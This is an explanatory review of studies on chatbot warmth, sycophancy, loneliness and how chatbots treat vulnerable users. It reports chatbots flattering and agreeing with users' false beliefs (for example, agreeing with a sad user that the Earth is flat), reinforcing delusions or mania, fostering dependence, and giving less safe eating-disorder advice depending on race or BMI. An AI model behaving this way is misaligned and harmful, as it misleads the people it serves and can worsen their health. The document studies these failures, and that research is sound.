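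An assistant would harm her by agreeing that she is at fault and could protect her by validating her refusal. A World Health Organization handbook advises health workers to assure women in such relationships that they are not to blame. Cheng and colleagues' measure would count "You did nothing wrong by refusing" as affirmation. Their critical chatbot would have told her that her refusal was unjustified, and if that had made her more willing to apologize, it would have harmed her.

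Chang and colleagues sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. In one reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash told the woman that her boyfriend's words were manipulation, then drafted a letter saying she had decided to share her location.

That study examined the models' replies, not their effects on women. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) likewise relies on experts' ratings of how safe the answers to abuse survivors' questions are. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues avoided clear-cut cases such as physical abuse. No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people in abusive relationships that they are right helps them.

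Such a benefit would not necessarily require the assistant to know the user's state. The woman and the man who announced the pregnancy differ partly in what they did. An assistant that judged each action on the facts could tell her that refusing to be tracked was reasonable, and tell him that his timing was hurtful, without being sycophantic to either.

A user's state could still matter when two people have done the same thing. Someone who forgot a friend's birthday and tends to blame themselves might benefit from hearing that it was a small mistake, while someone who never apologizes might use the same answer as an excuse. None of these experiments compared such people.

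The facts may also be hard to establish from one person's account. The woman describes her boyfriend's demand as a sign of love, so an assistant that accepts her description could miss that the demand is controlling. If he asked about the same quarrel, he might present himself as the one who was wronged, and an assistant that took his side would harm someone who was not in the conversation.

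## Warmth for people who are lonely or sad

In the experiments on quarrels, a friendlier tone changed little as long as the verdict stayed the same. But the researchers did not single out lonely or sad people, and warmth could matter more to that group.

A user's sadness might change what a warm chatbot says. If a woman writes that she has felt low all week and thinks her chest pain is just stress, a chatbot trained to be kind may avoid contradicting her and leave out the advice to see a doctor. The same words might also affect people differently. "I'm always here if you want to talk" could please a man with plenty of friends but give a lonely man a reason to stay at home. Researchers can detect the first effect by scoring the chatbot's answers to sad users, but to detect the second they have to measure how lonely users respond to its words.

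### Warm models make more mistakes when users are sad

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied how training a model to be warm affects its answers. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is the *Nature* version of their 2025 paper. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten answers.

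The original and warm versions answered the same questions from four tests, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and conspiracy theories. According to the paper's abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points in the warm versions. The average increase in the main analysis was smaller, about 7 percentage points on questions with nothing added. The original versions' error rates on those questions ranged from 4% to 35%.

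The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points. When the user expressed admiration or deference, it narrowed to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference.

The warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. When a question included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap between the warm and original models was 11 points. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

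Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest, which scored almost 9 points lower on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

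The rewriting instructions also asked for validation, so the warm models may have learned to agree with users as well as to be kind. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, led to smaller and less consistent losses. All five models date from 2024, and companies may train their current assistants in ways that avoid the problem.

A wrong answer about medicine is bad for both sad and cheerful users. If sad users get more wrong answers, warmth training does them more harm, but that alone doesn't mean it helps one group and harms the other. The extra errors could contribute to that outcome if the comfort outweighed the errors for cheerful users but not for sad ones, though sad users may also gain the most comfort. A model that stayed accurate whatever the user's mood would avoid this harm without having to treat sad users differently.

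### Four weeks of conversations with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the people using a chatbot rather than the chatbot's answers. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot form (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or anything the participant liked). In a personal conversation, a participant might ask for help reflecting on what they were grateful for.

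Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and participants socialized slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so both changes could have come from something else, such as holidays or the season.

Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who used text. They were also less emotionally dependent, meaning they felt less need for the chatbot and less distress at being apart from it. The effects were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one.

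This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the voices affected how long people used the chatbot. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who spends six minutes a day typing to a chatbot may be more drawn to it than someone who spends six minutes talking to one, so comparing people who spent equal time loses some of the protection random assignment gives against such differences.

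The trial also did not isolate warmth. The engaging voice differed from the neutral one in what it said as well as how it sounded. By the researchers' automated count, the text chatbot gave empathetic responses most often, in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. Comparing the two voices is the closest test of warmth, and their coefficients for loneliness were almost the same.

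Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and became more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign how long people talked, so this does not show that long conversations cause loneliness. They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened in their lives during the study. A participant whose partner left in the second week might become lonelier and, for the same reason, talk with ChatGPT for longer.

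Fang and colleagues also examined whether the chatbot's effects depended on how participants were doing at the start. Lonely participants tended to remain lonely, though slightly less so. This improvement may not be due to the chatbot, because people with extreme scores usually score closer to the average when measured again.

A few differences between the randomly assigned conditions did depend on participants' initial state. Among people who started out more dependent on the chatbot, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those with text. Personal conversations also reduced dependence in this group, compared with open-ended ones. Among people who socialized little at first, personal conversations led to even less socializing.

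These results suggest that a user's state can matter, but they do not support a simple warning against warmth for vulnerable people, because the engaging voice did better among more dependent participants. The researchers measured "initial" dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week. The average was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few can have been very dependent. The significant differences the researchers describe are in dependence, problematic use and socializing, and do not show whether the warmer chatbot made lonely people more or less lonely.

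People with a stronger tendency to become attached to other people finished the trial lonelier. This finding was exploratory, and they might have become lonelier without a chatbot too.

### Varying friendliness directly

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's manner more precisely by using a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait in its answers, or subtract to weaken it. Their vector was for "relationship-seeking," which includes warmth but also humor, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience.

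They used it to make five versions of Llama, from cold and formal to very friendly. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half discussed British politics.

In the first conversation, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Participants were in a slightly better mood after talking with the friendlier versions. Over the month, however, friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, a measure that combined loneliness with social contact. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was very small.

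The friendlier versions did not improve people's lives, but they did make people want more contact with AI. At the end of each week, participants who used them rated themselves about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, that the conversations were over. After the month, they were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in the future.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency, because these people liked the chatbot less as the month went on but became sadder to stop talking with it. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked with a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the friendly version also discussed emotional matters instead of politics. The classification is not a clinical diagnosis, and even a small rise in sadness could put a person in this group. Sadness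 rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

Attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of 0.5, halfway between the unmodified model and the friendliest version. The median model that companies released in 2025 corresponded to 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the peak.

The topic of conversation mattered too. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues also found slightly more loneliness after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. But talking about feelings with a chatbot may not be harmful. When Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with a separate sample who had used the chatbot only once, emotional conversations made no difference and political ones appeared to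 help. They did not randomly assign people between the two samples, so that comparison is only suggestive.

Like warmth training, the steering vector changed how much the model agreed with people. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, over a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial used. So the trial cannot separate the effects of a friendly manner from those of agreement.

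A chatbot's agreement can apparently make human company less satisfying, even without extra warmth. In a three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues, all the chatbots had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to users' views. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt that people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic one, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in participants' satisfaction with their social lives.

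### Compared with games, journals and people

Testing whether a friendly chatbot is better than none requires a comparison group that doesn't use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

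By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The trial gives some reassurance about dependence. In a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 62% of respondents from the word-game group said they had kept playing, compared with 22% from the Replika group who said they had kept chatting. But the participants had not sought out a companion chatbot, and people who do may find it harder to stop.

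Guingrich and Graziano also compared 31 Replika users who were more vulnerable with 47 who were less vulnerable, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures. The two groups reported about the same amount of impact on their social lives. This result can't show whether Replika helped one group and harmed the other, because the measure ignored whether the impact was good or bad. Participants rated the impact from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers scored how far each answer was from the midpoint of 4, so answers of 2 and 6 both scored 2. If Replika had harmed every vulnerable user and helped everyone else by the same amount, the two groups would have had identical scores.

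*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) studied 296 first-semester university students who spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing short journal entries. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that Sam was no more effective than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. A fellow student can become a friend in a way that Sam cannot, so a warmer chatbot might still be less effective.

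Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell about 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. This group also had more in-person contact, and some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI.

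Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so its warmth probably hadn't kept them from other people. They also knew how long they had to go without AI, and may have expected to feel more connected. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how much time people usually spent with AI each day. This is another reason to doubt that time spent with chatbots directly caused the loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial, although participants in the two studies used chatbots for different purposes.

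### Chatbots built to treat distress

Chatbots can help people with clinical problems, at least when clinicians design them for that purpose. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which they developed from therapist-patient dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy. They randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

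Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That figure probably includes some improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

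Participants rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. This may have contributed to the improvement, but the trial did not compare a warm Therabot with a cold one, so the benefit could have come mainly from the CBT. Some of it could also have come from daily attention or the expectation of immediate help, which people on the waiting list did not have.

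Staff also oversaw Therabot, intervening 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correcting 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), warn that existing companion chatbots have not been trained or evaluated for treating clinical symptoms.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tests a similar idea on people with a more ordinary kind of sadness. Participants who had gone through a breakup either had one session with a chatbot or only completed assessments. The paper reports a sustained reduction in distress. This chatbot also offered more than comfort, because it helped people reconsider their beliefs about the breakup.

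Lonely people may also want more than comfort. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness designed their own chatbots. Some wanted emotional support, while others wanted a partner for intellectual conversation or help confronting the causes of their stress. The study did not test whether any of these chatbots reduced loneliness.

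### Does the value of warmth reverse?

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. It argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, which helps some people and harms others. Interviews can suggest this idea but cannot test it, because nobody knows how these people would have felt without their companions.

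Lonely people seem to use chatbots differently. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which people with smaller offline social circles were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and those who did had lower well-being. But the chatbot may not be the cause, since people who are already unhappy may turn to it for company.

The clearest difference between users is in the accuracy of warm models' answers to sad people. No trial described here shows that warmth helps some users and harms others. The trials also don't establish that warmth helps lonely people less, since Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit for the average user.

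An average effect of zero can hide benefits to some people and harm to others. Suppose a friendly manner improves emotional health by 0.05 standard deviations in four-fifths of people and worsens it by 0.20 in the loneliest fifth. The gains and losses cancel out, so a trial that reports only the average would show no effect.

Kirk and colleagues' data could show such a pattern, because they measured loneliness before the trial and randomly assigned how friendly the chatbot was. Their main analysis combines lonely participants with everyone else. The width of their confidence interval suggests that comparing the loneliest fifth with the rest would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations in the effect of friendliness on emotional health. The difference in the invented example is 0.25, so the comparison would very probably detect it.

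## Tests that change the user and watch the chatbot

The warmth trials followed real people, but researchers cannot ethically give people with psychosis or severe OCD weeks of replies that might make them worse. An audit avoids this problem by using invented users. Researchers change who is asking, collect the chatbot's answers, and have an expert or another language model rate them.

Three audits do this in different ways. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model play users with various mental health problems. Kempermann and colleagues had a judge model rate identical answers with and without a description of the user. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, gave chatbots the same questions from an eating disorder forum with different biographies attached. Each audit holds something different fixed:

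| Audit | User's words | Chatbot's answer | What the judge model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Vary | Varies | The conversation |
| Kempermann and colleagues, first study | Fixed | Fixed | Question and answer, with or without a user profile |
| Wang and colleagues | Question fixed, biography varies | Varies | Question, biography (if any) and answer |

All three report judged safety, and none measured how an answer affected anyone.

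### Thirty kinds of simulated user

Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, SIM-VAIL, looks for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops," in which a chatbot's supportive behavior repeatedly fits what keeps a user's disorder going. The researchers chose five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). They combined each with six things a user might want from a chatbot: confirmation of a belief, permission for a risky action, reassurance, a close bond, agreement that symptoms are trivial, or admiration for an extreme state.

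Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 users from a short brief. For the OCD user who wants reassurance, it was told to ask repeatedly for certainty and guarantees "whenever doubt reappears." For the OCD user who wants admiration, it was told to present constant checking as a sign of unusual responsibility. Each user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, with one user message and one reply counting as a turn.

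Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every turn and every whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures related to mental health. One measured concerning behavior in general, and others measured particular problems, such as sycophancy, encouraging dependence, feeding cycles of reassurance, and stigmatizing the user.

On the general measure, the chatbots' behavior was most worrying with users who had psychosis or mania and least worrying with those who had OCD. Scores also varied with what users wanted, and were highest for admiration or a close bond and lowest for reassurance. The journal version, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, also puts psychosis and mania highest and OCD lowest, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

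The effect of the user's aim depended on the user's vulnerability. For example, the chatbot was especially likely to give a worrying response when a depressed user sought admiration or a user with psychosis sought a close bond. In the preprint, this interaction was statistically significant (F(20,540) = 3.52, P < 0.001) and, by a standard conversion, accounted for about 12% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Slides that Weilnhammer and colleagues presented in March 2026 give a revised result (F(20,810) = 26.14), which converts to a much larger share, about 39%.

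This interaction is between two features of the user, and the outcome is the chatbot's behavior rather than the user's wellbeing. SIM-VAIL can therefore show that chatbots go wrong in different ways with different users, but not that the same behavior helps one user and harms another.

The preprint also included only users with a vulnerability. Weilnhammer and colleagues later added users without one, and according to the slides, the chatbots' scores were lower with these users (P < 0.001). The lower scores show less risk but not a benefit, because the scale runs from no concerning behavior to clearly harmful behavior and cannot record whether validation did an ordinary user good. Ordinary users may also give a chatbot fewer chances to go wrong, for example because they don't express delusions it could endorse.

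### Why simulated users with OCD scored low

The low scores for OCD are surprising, because clinicians have a more detailed account of how reassurance does harm in OCD than in any other disorder. Perhaps the chatbots handled these users well. They did worse when users relied on the chatbot as their main way to calm down, or asked for help making checking and cleaning rituals more efficient.

The general measure may also miss the problem. Its examples of concerning behavior include deception, severe sycophancy and endorsing harmful actions, and a friendly, accurate answer about a mole resembles none of these. SIM-VAIL has a separate measure for reassurance, which covers repeatedly telling a user with OCD that they are completely safe. But a developer who looked only at the general measure could conclude that OCD needs little attention.

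SIM-VAIL also stops each conversation after ten turns, so it would miss someone like the second sender of the mole message, who had asked forty times that day. It would also miss someone who opens a new chat each time the doubt returns.

A high score on the reassurance measure would show that a chatbot did what clinicians warn against, but not that it made anyone's OCD worse.

### How risk builds up over a conversation

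The chatbots' behavior tended to become more worrying as conversations went on. This increase was steeper with users who had mania or psychosis, and earlier and sharper with users who wanted a close bond or admiration. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns: risk stayed low throughout, climbed gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell.

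Some of the rise may come from the simulated users. Several briefs told the model playing the user to increase the pressure gradually, for example by slowly making the chatbot the user's main source of emotional support. This would make the later messages harder for any chatbot to answer well. The model playing the user could also rewind a conversation to try another message, and could write the first words of the chatbot's reply. The University of Oxford warns in its announcement of the journal version that the results do not estimate how often such conversations occur in ordinary use.

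The average could also understate the rise. The model playing the user could end a conversation early if it judged that the chatbot had already failed. Some of the worst conversations would then contribute nothing to the scores for later turns.

For the journal version, the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation and let the conversation continue. The later exchanges became safer, and Becker's Behavioral Health reports that the effect lasted for five more turns. Mehta and colleagues found signs of a similar carry-over from one reply to the next in chat logs, but could not establish the cause. In the simulation, the researchers made the change themselves, so the replacement very probably caused the improvement.

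A real person might respond less readily than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably adjusts its next message to whatever the chatbot just wrote. Someone who has believed for months that the neighbors are watching may still believe it after one careful reply.

### Two axes of risk and a possible trade-off

Weilnhammer and colleagues used principal component analysis to test whether the kind of risk varied as well as the amount. This method finds the combinations of scores on which the conversations differ most. The first combination accounted for 62.4% of the variation in the 13 scores. It ranged from good therapeutic quality at one end to concerning behavior, sycophancy and support for false beliefs or risky actions at the other.

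The second axis accounted for 8.5% and separated dependence, avoidance and reassurance at one end from stigma and harm to other people at the other. Conversations with users who had depression, OCD or insecure attachment fell nearer the first end, and those with users who had psychosis or mania fell nearer the second. The kind of risk therefore varied with the user, but conversations differed far more in the amount of risk than in the kind.

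The researchers conclude that reducing one kind of harm could increase another. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot to stop reassuring people with OCD might produce one that dismisses them. That chatbot would score better on reassurance but worse on stigma.

However, the scores are weak evidence for such a trade-off. The method requires the second axis to be at right angles to the first, so if the first is roughly an average of all the risks, the second must put some risks at one end and some at the other, whatever the data. The pattern could also come from differences between users. People with OCD ask for reassurance and people with mania ask for support with reckless plans, so a chatbot could fail in different ways with each without trading one kind of safety for another.

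A direct test would be to instruct the same chatbot to give less reassurance, repeat the conversations, and check whether stigma scores rise. The preprint did not test any such change.

### The same answer with and without a user profile

Kempermann and colleagues came closer to the question of reversal because they kept the chatbot's answer the same. They collected Reddit posts asking for advice on health or money and had GPT-4o turn them into general questions with no personal details, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. They put 48 of these questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

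Professionals with experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client had a profile of 14 facts, such as income, debt, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as low income, poor health and few friends.

OpenAI's o3 model judged each answer on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and how well the answer protected against it. It then gave an overall rating from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). In context-blind scoring, it saw only the question and answer. In context-aware scoring, it also saw the profile and rated how safe the answer was for that person. Averaged over the three chatbots, the ratings were:

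| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

All three chatbots showed this pattern. The context-blind rating was about right for medium-vulnerability users seeking financial advice. It was slightly too harsh for low-vulnerability users and about two points too generous for the most vulnerable.

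The judge's instructions probably explain part of the gap. In context-aware scoring, they allowed the judge to rate an answer one point higher for users with strong resources and one point lower for users with several constraints. These adjustments could account for up to half of the drop for the most vulnerable users, and for as much as 2 of the roughly 2.5 points between the least and most vulnerable. The paper does not report how often the judge made them.

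One of the paper's invented users is Aisha, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asks how someone could lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommends eating a bit less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. It ends by advising anyone with a history of disordered eating to see a professional. The judge rated advice like this 5 without a user profile and 2 or 3 with one, because counting and measuring could trigger a relapse.

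A second example is less convincing. James, a delivery driver with two children, earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards. He asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The chatbot suggests putting the money in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues call this financially damaging because, by their figures, he pays 20% interest on his debt and would earn only 4% on his savings. At those rates, waiting would cost him about $47 a month. But the next step in the same answer is to pay off expensive debt, so he would lose little if he read on and followed the advice.

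These ratings show a large difference between users, but not a reversal, which would require a second answer that is better for Aisha and worse for an ordinary user. An answer can be less safe for Aisha than for other people and still be the best available for everyone. A mention of eating disorders at the start, before any advice about weighing, might protect her and take other people only a few seconds to read.

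Weight-loss advice is still one of the more plausible candidates. A weekly weigh-in could help an adult whose doctor has told him to lose weight, but it could also contribute to Aisha's relapse.

### What happens when users reveal more

In real life, Aisha might mention her anorexia. In their second study, Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers instead of keeping the answers fixed. This tested whether a chatbot gives safer advice when the question includes more information about the user.

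The researchers chose the facts using two rankings for each theme. Ten professionals ranked the 14 facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two rankings were very similar, with an average of 4.5 of the top five facts in common for health themes and 3.75 for financial ones.

That similarity is less reassuring for topics where the professionals agreed less about what mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.84 for advice about debt but only 0.15 for advice about substance use, so their combined ranking for substance use may not identify the facts that matter most.

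Revealing five facts raised the judge's context-aware rating of answers to the most vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4. In financial advice, the gap between context-blind and context-aware ratings fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9, depending on the chatbot. In Claude Sonnet 4's health advice, it fell from 2.2 points to 1.4.

Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic disclosure cannot close the gap. But the remaining gap in financial advice was smaller than the one-point deduction the instructions allowed for highly vulnerable users. If the judge often applied that deduction, disclosing five facts may have removed most of the real difference. The evidence that disclosure falls short is stronger for health, at least with Claude Sonnet 4.

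When the chatbots in the study wrote answers for a vulnerable user, the judge rated those answers only for that user. Rating the same answers for low-vulnerability users would show whether those users lose anything when a chatbot gives everyone the more careful version.

Users may disclose less than the study assumed, because they ranked what they thought they would mention, not what they had written. Someone can rank health near the top and still keep an eating disorder secret.

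### Eating disorder questions with different biographies

Wang and colleagues explain that people with eating disorders often experience strict dieting as progress toward a personal goal, not as a symptom, so they may see nothing to disclose. A chatbot then has to recognize the problem from the way they write. In one typical question, a user asks how to lose 20 pounds in a month and uses "UGW," short for ultimate goal weight, a common abbreviation in online eating disorder communities.

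The researchers took 97 questions from an online forum for people affected by eating disorders and gave them to three models with publicly available weights (GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6). Each model received every question once by itself and 16 times with a short invented biography. The biographies imitated social media profiles, with details such as hobbies. Each also revealed two of three traits: race (white, Black or Asian), gender (male or female) and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). About 70% contained an explicit sign of an eating disorder, such as a mention of relapsing.

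Claude rated each answer for seven kinds of harm, including encouraging disordered behavior, helping someone hide symptoms, and reinforcing stereotypes about who gets eating disorders. In each category, an answer earned 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The score is the total as a percentage of the 14 possible points, so a one-level change in one category changes the score by about 7 percentage points.

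Adding a biography raised average safety scores by 6 to 8 points. High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a biography. The models almost never refused to answer, so the improvement came from the content of their answers.

Signs of an eating disorder seem to explain most of the benefit. Biographies that included such signs, 70% of the total, raised scores by 10 to 14 points. Biographies as a whole raised scores by only 6 to 8 points, so those with only other personal details probably did little to help and may even have made answers less safe.

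Despite this improvement, scores fell for stereotypes about eating disorders. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models became more cautious but often failed to correct misconceptions in the question, such as a narrow idea of what an eating disorder looks like.

The models also gave safer answers to some people than to others who asked the same question. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher, and Qwen about 25 points higher, when the user had a low BMI than when the user had a high one. A 15-point difference is roughly the same as scoring one level worse in two of the seven categories. Women got safer answers than men, and white users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were mostly under 5 points. Scores for Black and Asian users were about the same.

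Wang and colleagues think the models have learned the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. This fits all three gaps, but the largest may also have other causes. Each biography that mentioned BMI gave both a current value and a goal. A thin person who wants to become thinner is in more obvious medical danger, which could justifiably make a model more careful. That would not excuse riskier answers to heavier users, who can also have serious eating disorders.

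The judge also read the biographies, so its standard could change along with the answers. This probably strengthens the overall result, because knowing that a user has an eating disorder should make a judge stricter, yet the scores went up. The effect on the BMI comparison is harder to predict. The judge would understate the gap if it was stricter about answers to thin users, and exaggerate it if it was especially strict about dieting advice to heavier users. Rating every answer both with and without the biography would separate changes in the answers from changes in the judge's standard.

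The questions in all these comparisons come from a forum for people with eating disorders, so the person asking probably has one. The audit therefore cannot show whether an answer that protects these users would deprive an ordinary dieter of useful advice. It does show that a chatbot can adapt to the wrong feature of a user. The models' answers changed with the user's race, although nothing in the study suggests that a crash diet is less dangerous for a Black woman with anorexia than for a white one. Race is therefore not a user state by the definition used here.

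### How far clinicians checked the judge models

All these results depend on judge models, and the researchers tested them against clinicians to very different degrees.

For SIM-VAIL, a psychiatrist reviewed a random 15% of the conversations, or about 120. According to the March slides, the intraclass correlation between his ratings and the judge's was 0.73, which is fairly good (1 would be perfect agreement). But the psychiatrist was the paper's lead author and had helped choose the 13 measures, so an outside clinician might have agreed less with the judge. The University of Oxford reports that the journal version found "substantial agreement" with clinicians.

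The other checks on that judge are less informative. When GPT-5.2 scored the same conversations, its ratings correlated at 0.9 with those of Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the users and received the lowest risk scores of the nine chatbots, so the judge might have favored other Claude models. The correlation makes that less likely, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

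The researchers also told Grok 4 to write very safe and very risky replies, using the judge's own descriptions of each risk. In the typical case, the judge would rate a risky reply as riskier than a safe one 98% of the time. Deliberately extreme replies are much easier to spot than kind replies that have begun to reinforce a compulsion.

Kempermann and colleagues revised their judge's instructions until its reasoning on sample answers looked sound. They did not compare its ratings with those of experts, which they acknowledge is a fundamental limitation. They take the fact that the pattern was the same for all three chatbots and both kinds of advice as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable, but a judge that was too harsh on answers to poor or ill people would also produce the same pattern every time.

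Wang and colleagues had one clinician with expertise in eating disorders rate answers to 30 of the questions, which produced 628 ratings. The clinician chose the same risk level as the judge 74% of the time. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.77. The judge rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the models' answers were probably less safe than their scores indicate.

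The clinician rated only answers to questions without a biography. The check therefore supports the judge's general ability to recognize risk, but does not test whether it treats thin and heavy users alike. Agreement was also weakest (0.54) for stereotypes about eating disorders, the category in which a biography seemed to make answers worse, so that finding is less certain than the others.

### Simulated users and real ones

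The models in these audits also become outdated quickly. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organization, published a much larger evaluation, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions from at least eight companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. SIM-VAIL also found newer models safer than older ones, except for Grok.

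Transluce also took more care to make its users realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymized information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and more than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviors to look for. The evaluation covers suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, but not OCD, so it does not measure whether newer models handle repeated requests for reassurance better.

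Researchers can also study how chatbots respond to real people whose condition has been measured. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analyzed conversations that 110 people had with GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, along with conversations donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. The participants had completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness. GPT-4.1 asked those at higher psychological risk fewer follow-up questions, and it asked distressed users progressively fewer questions over the four weeks.

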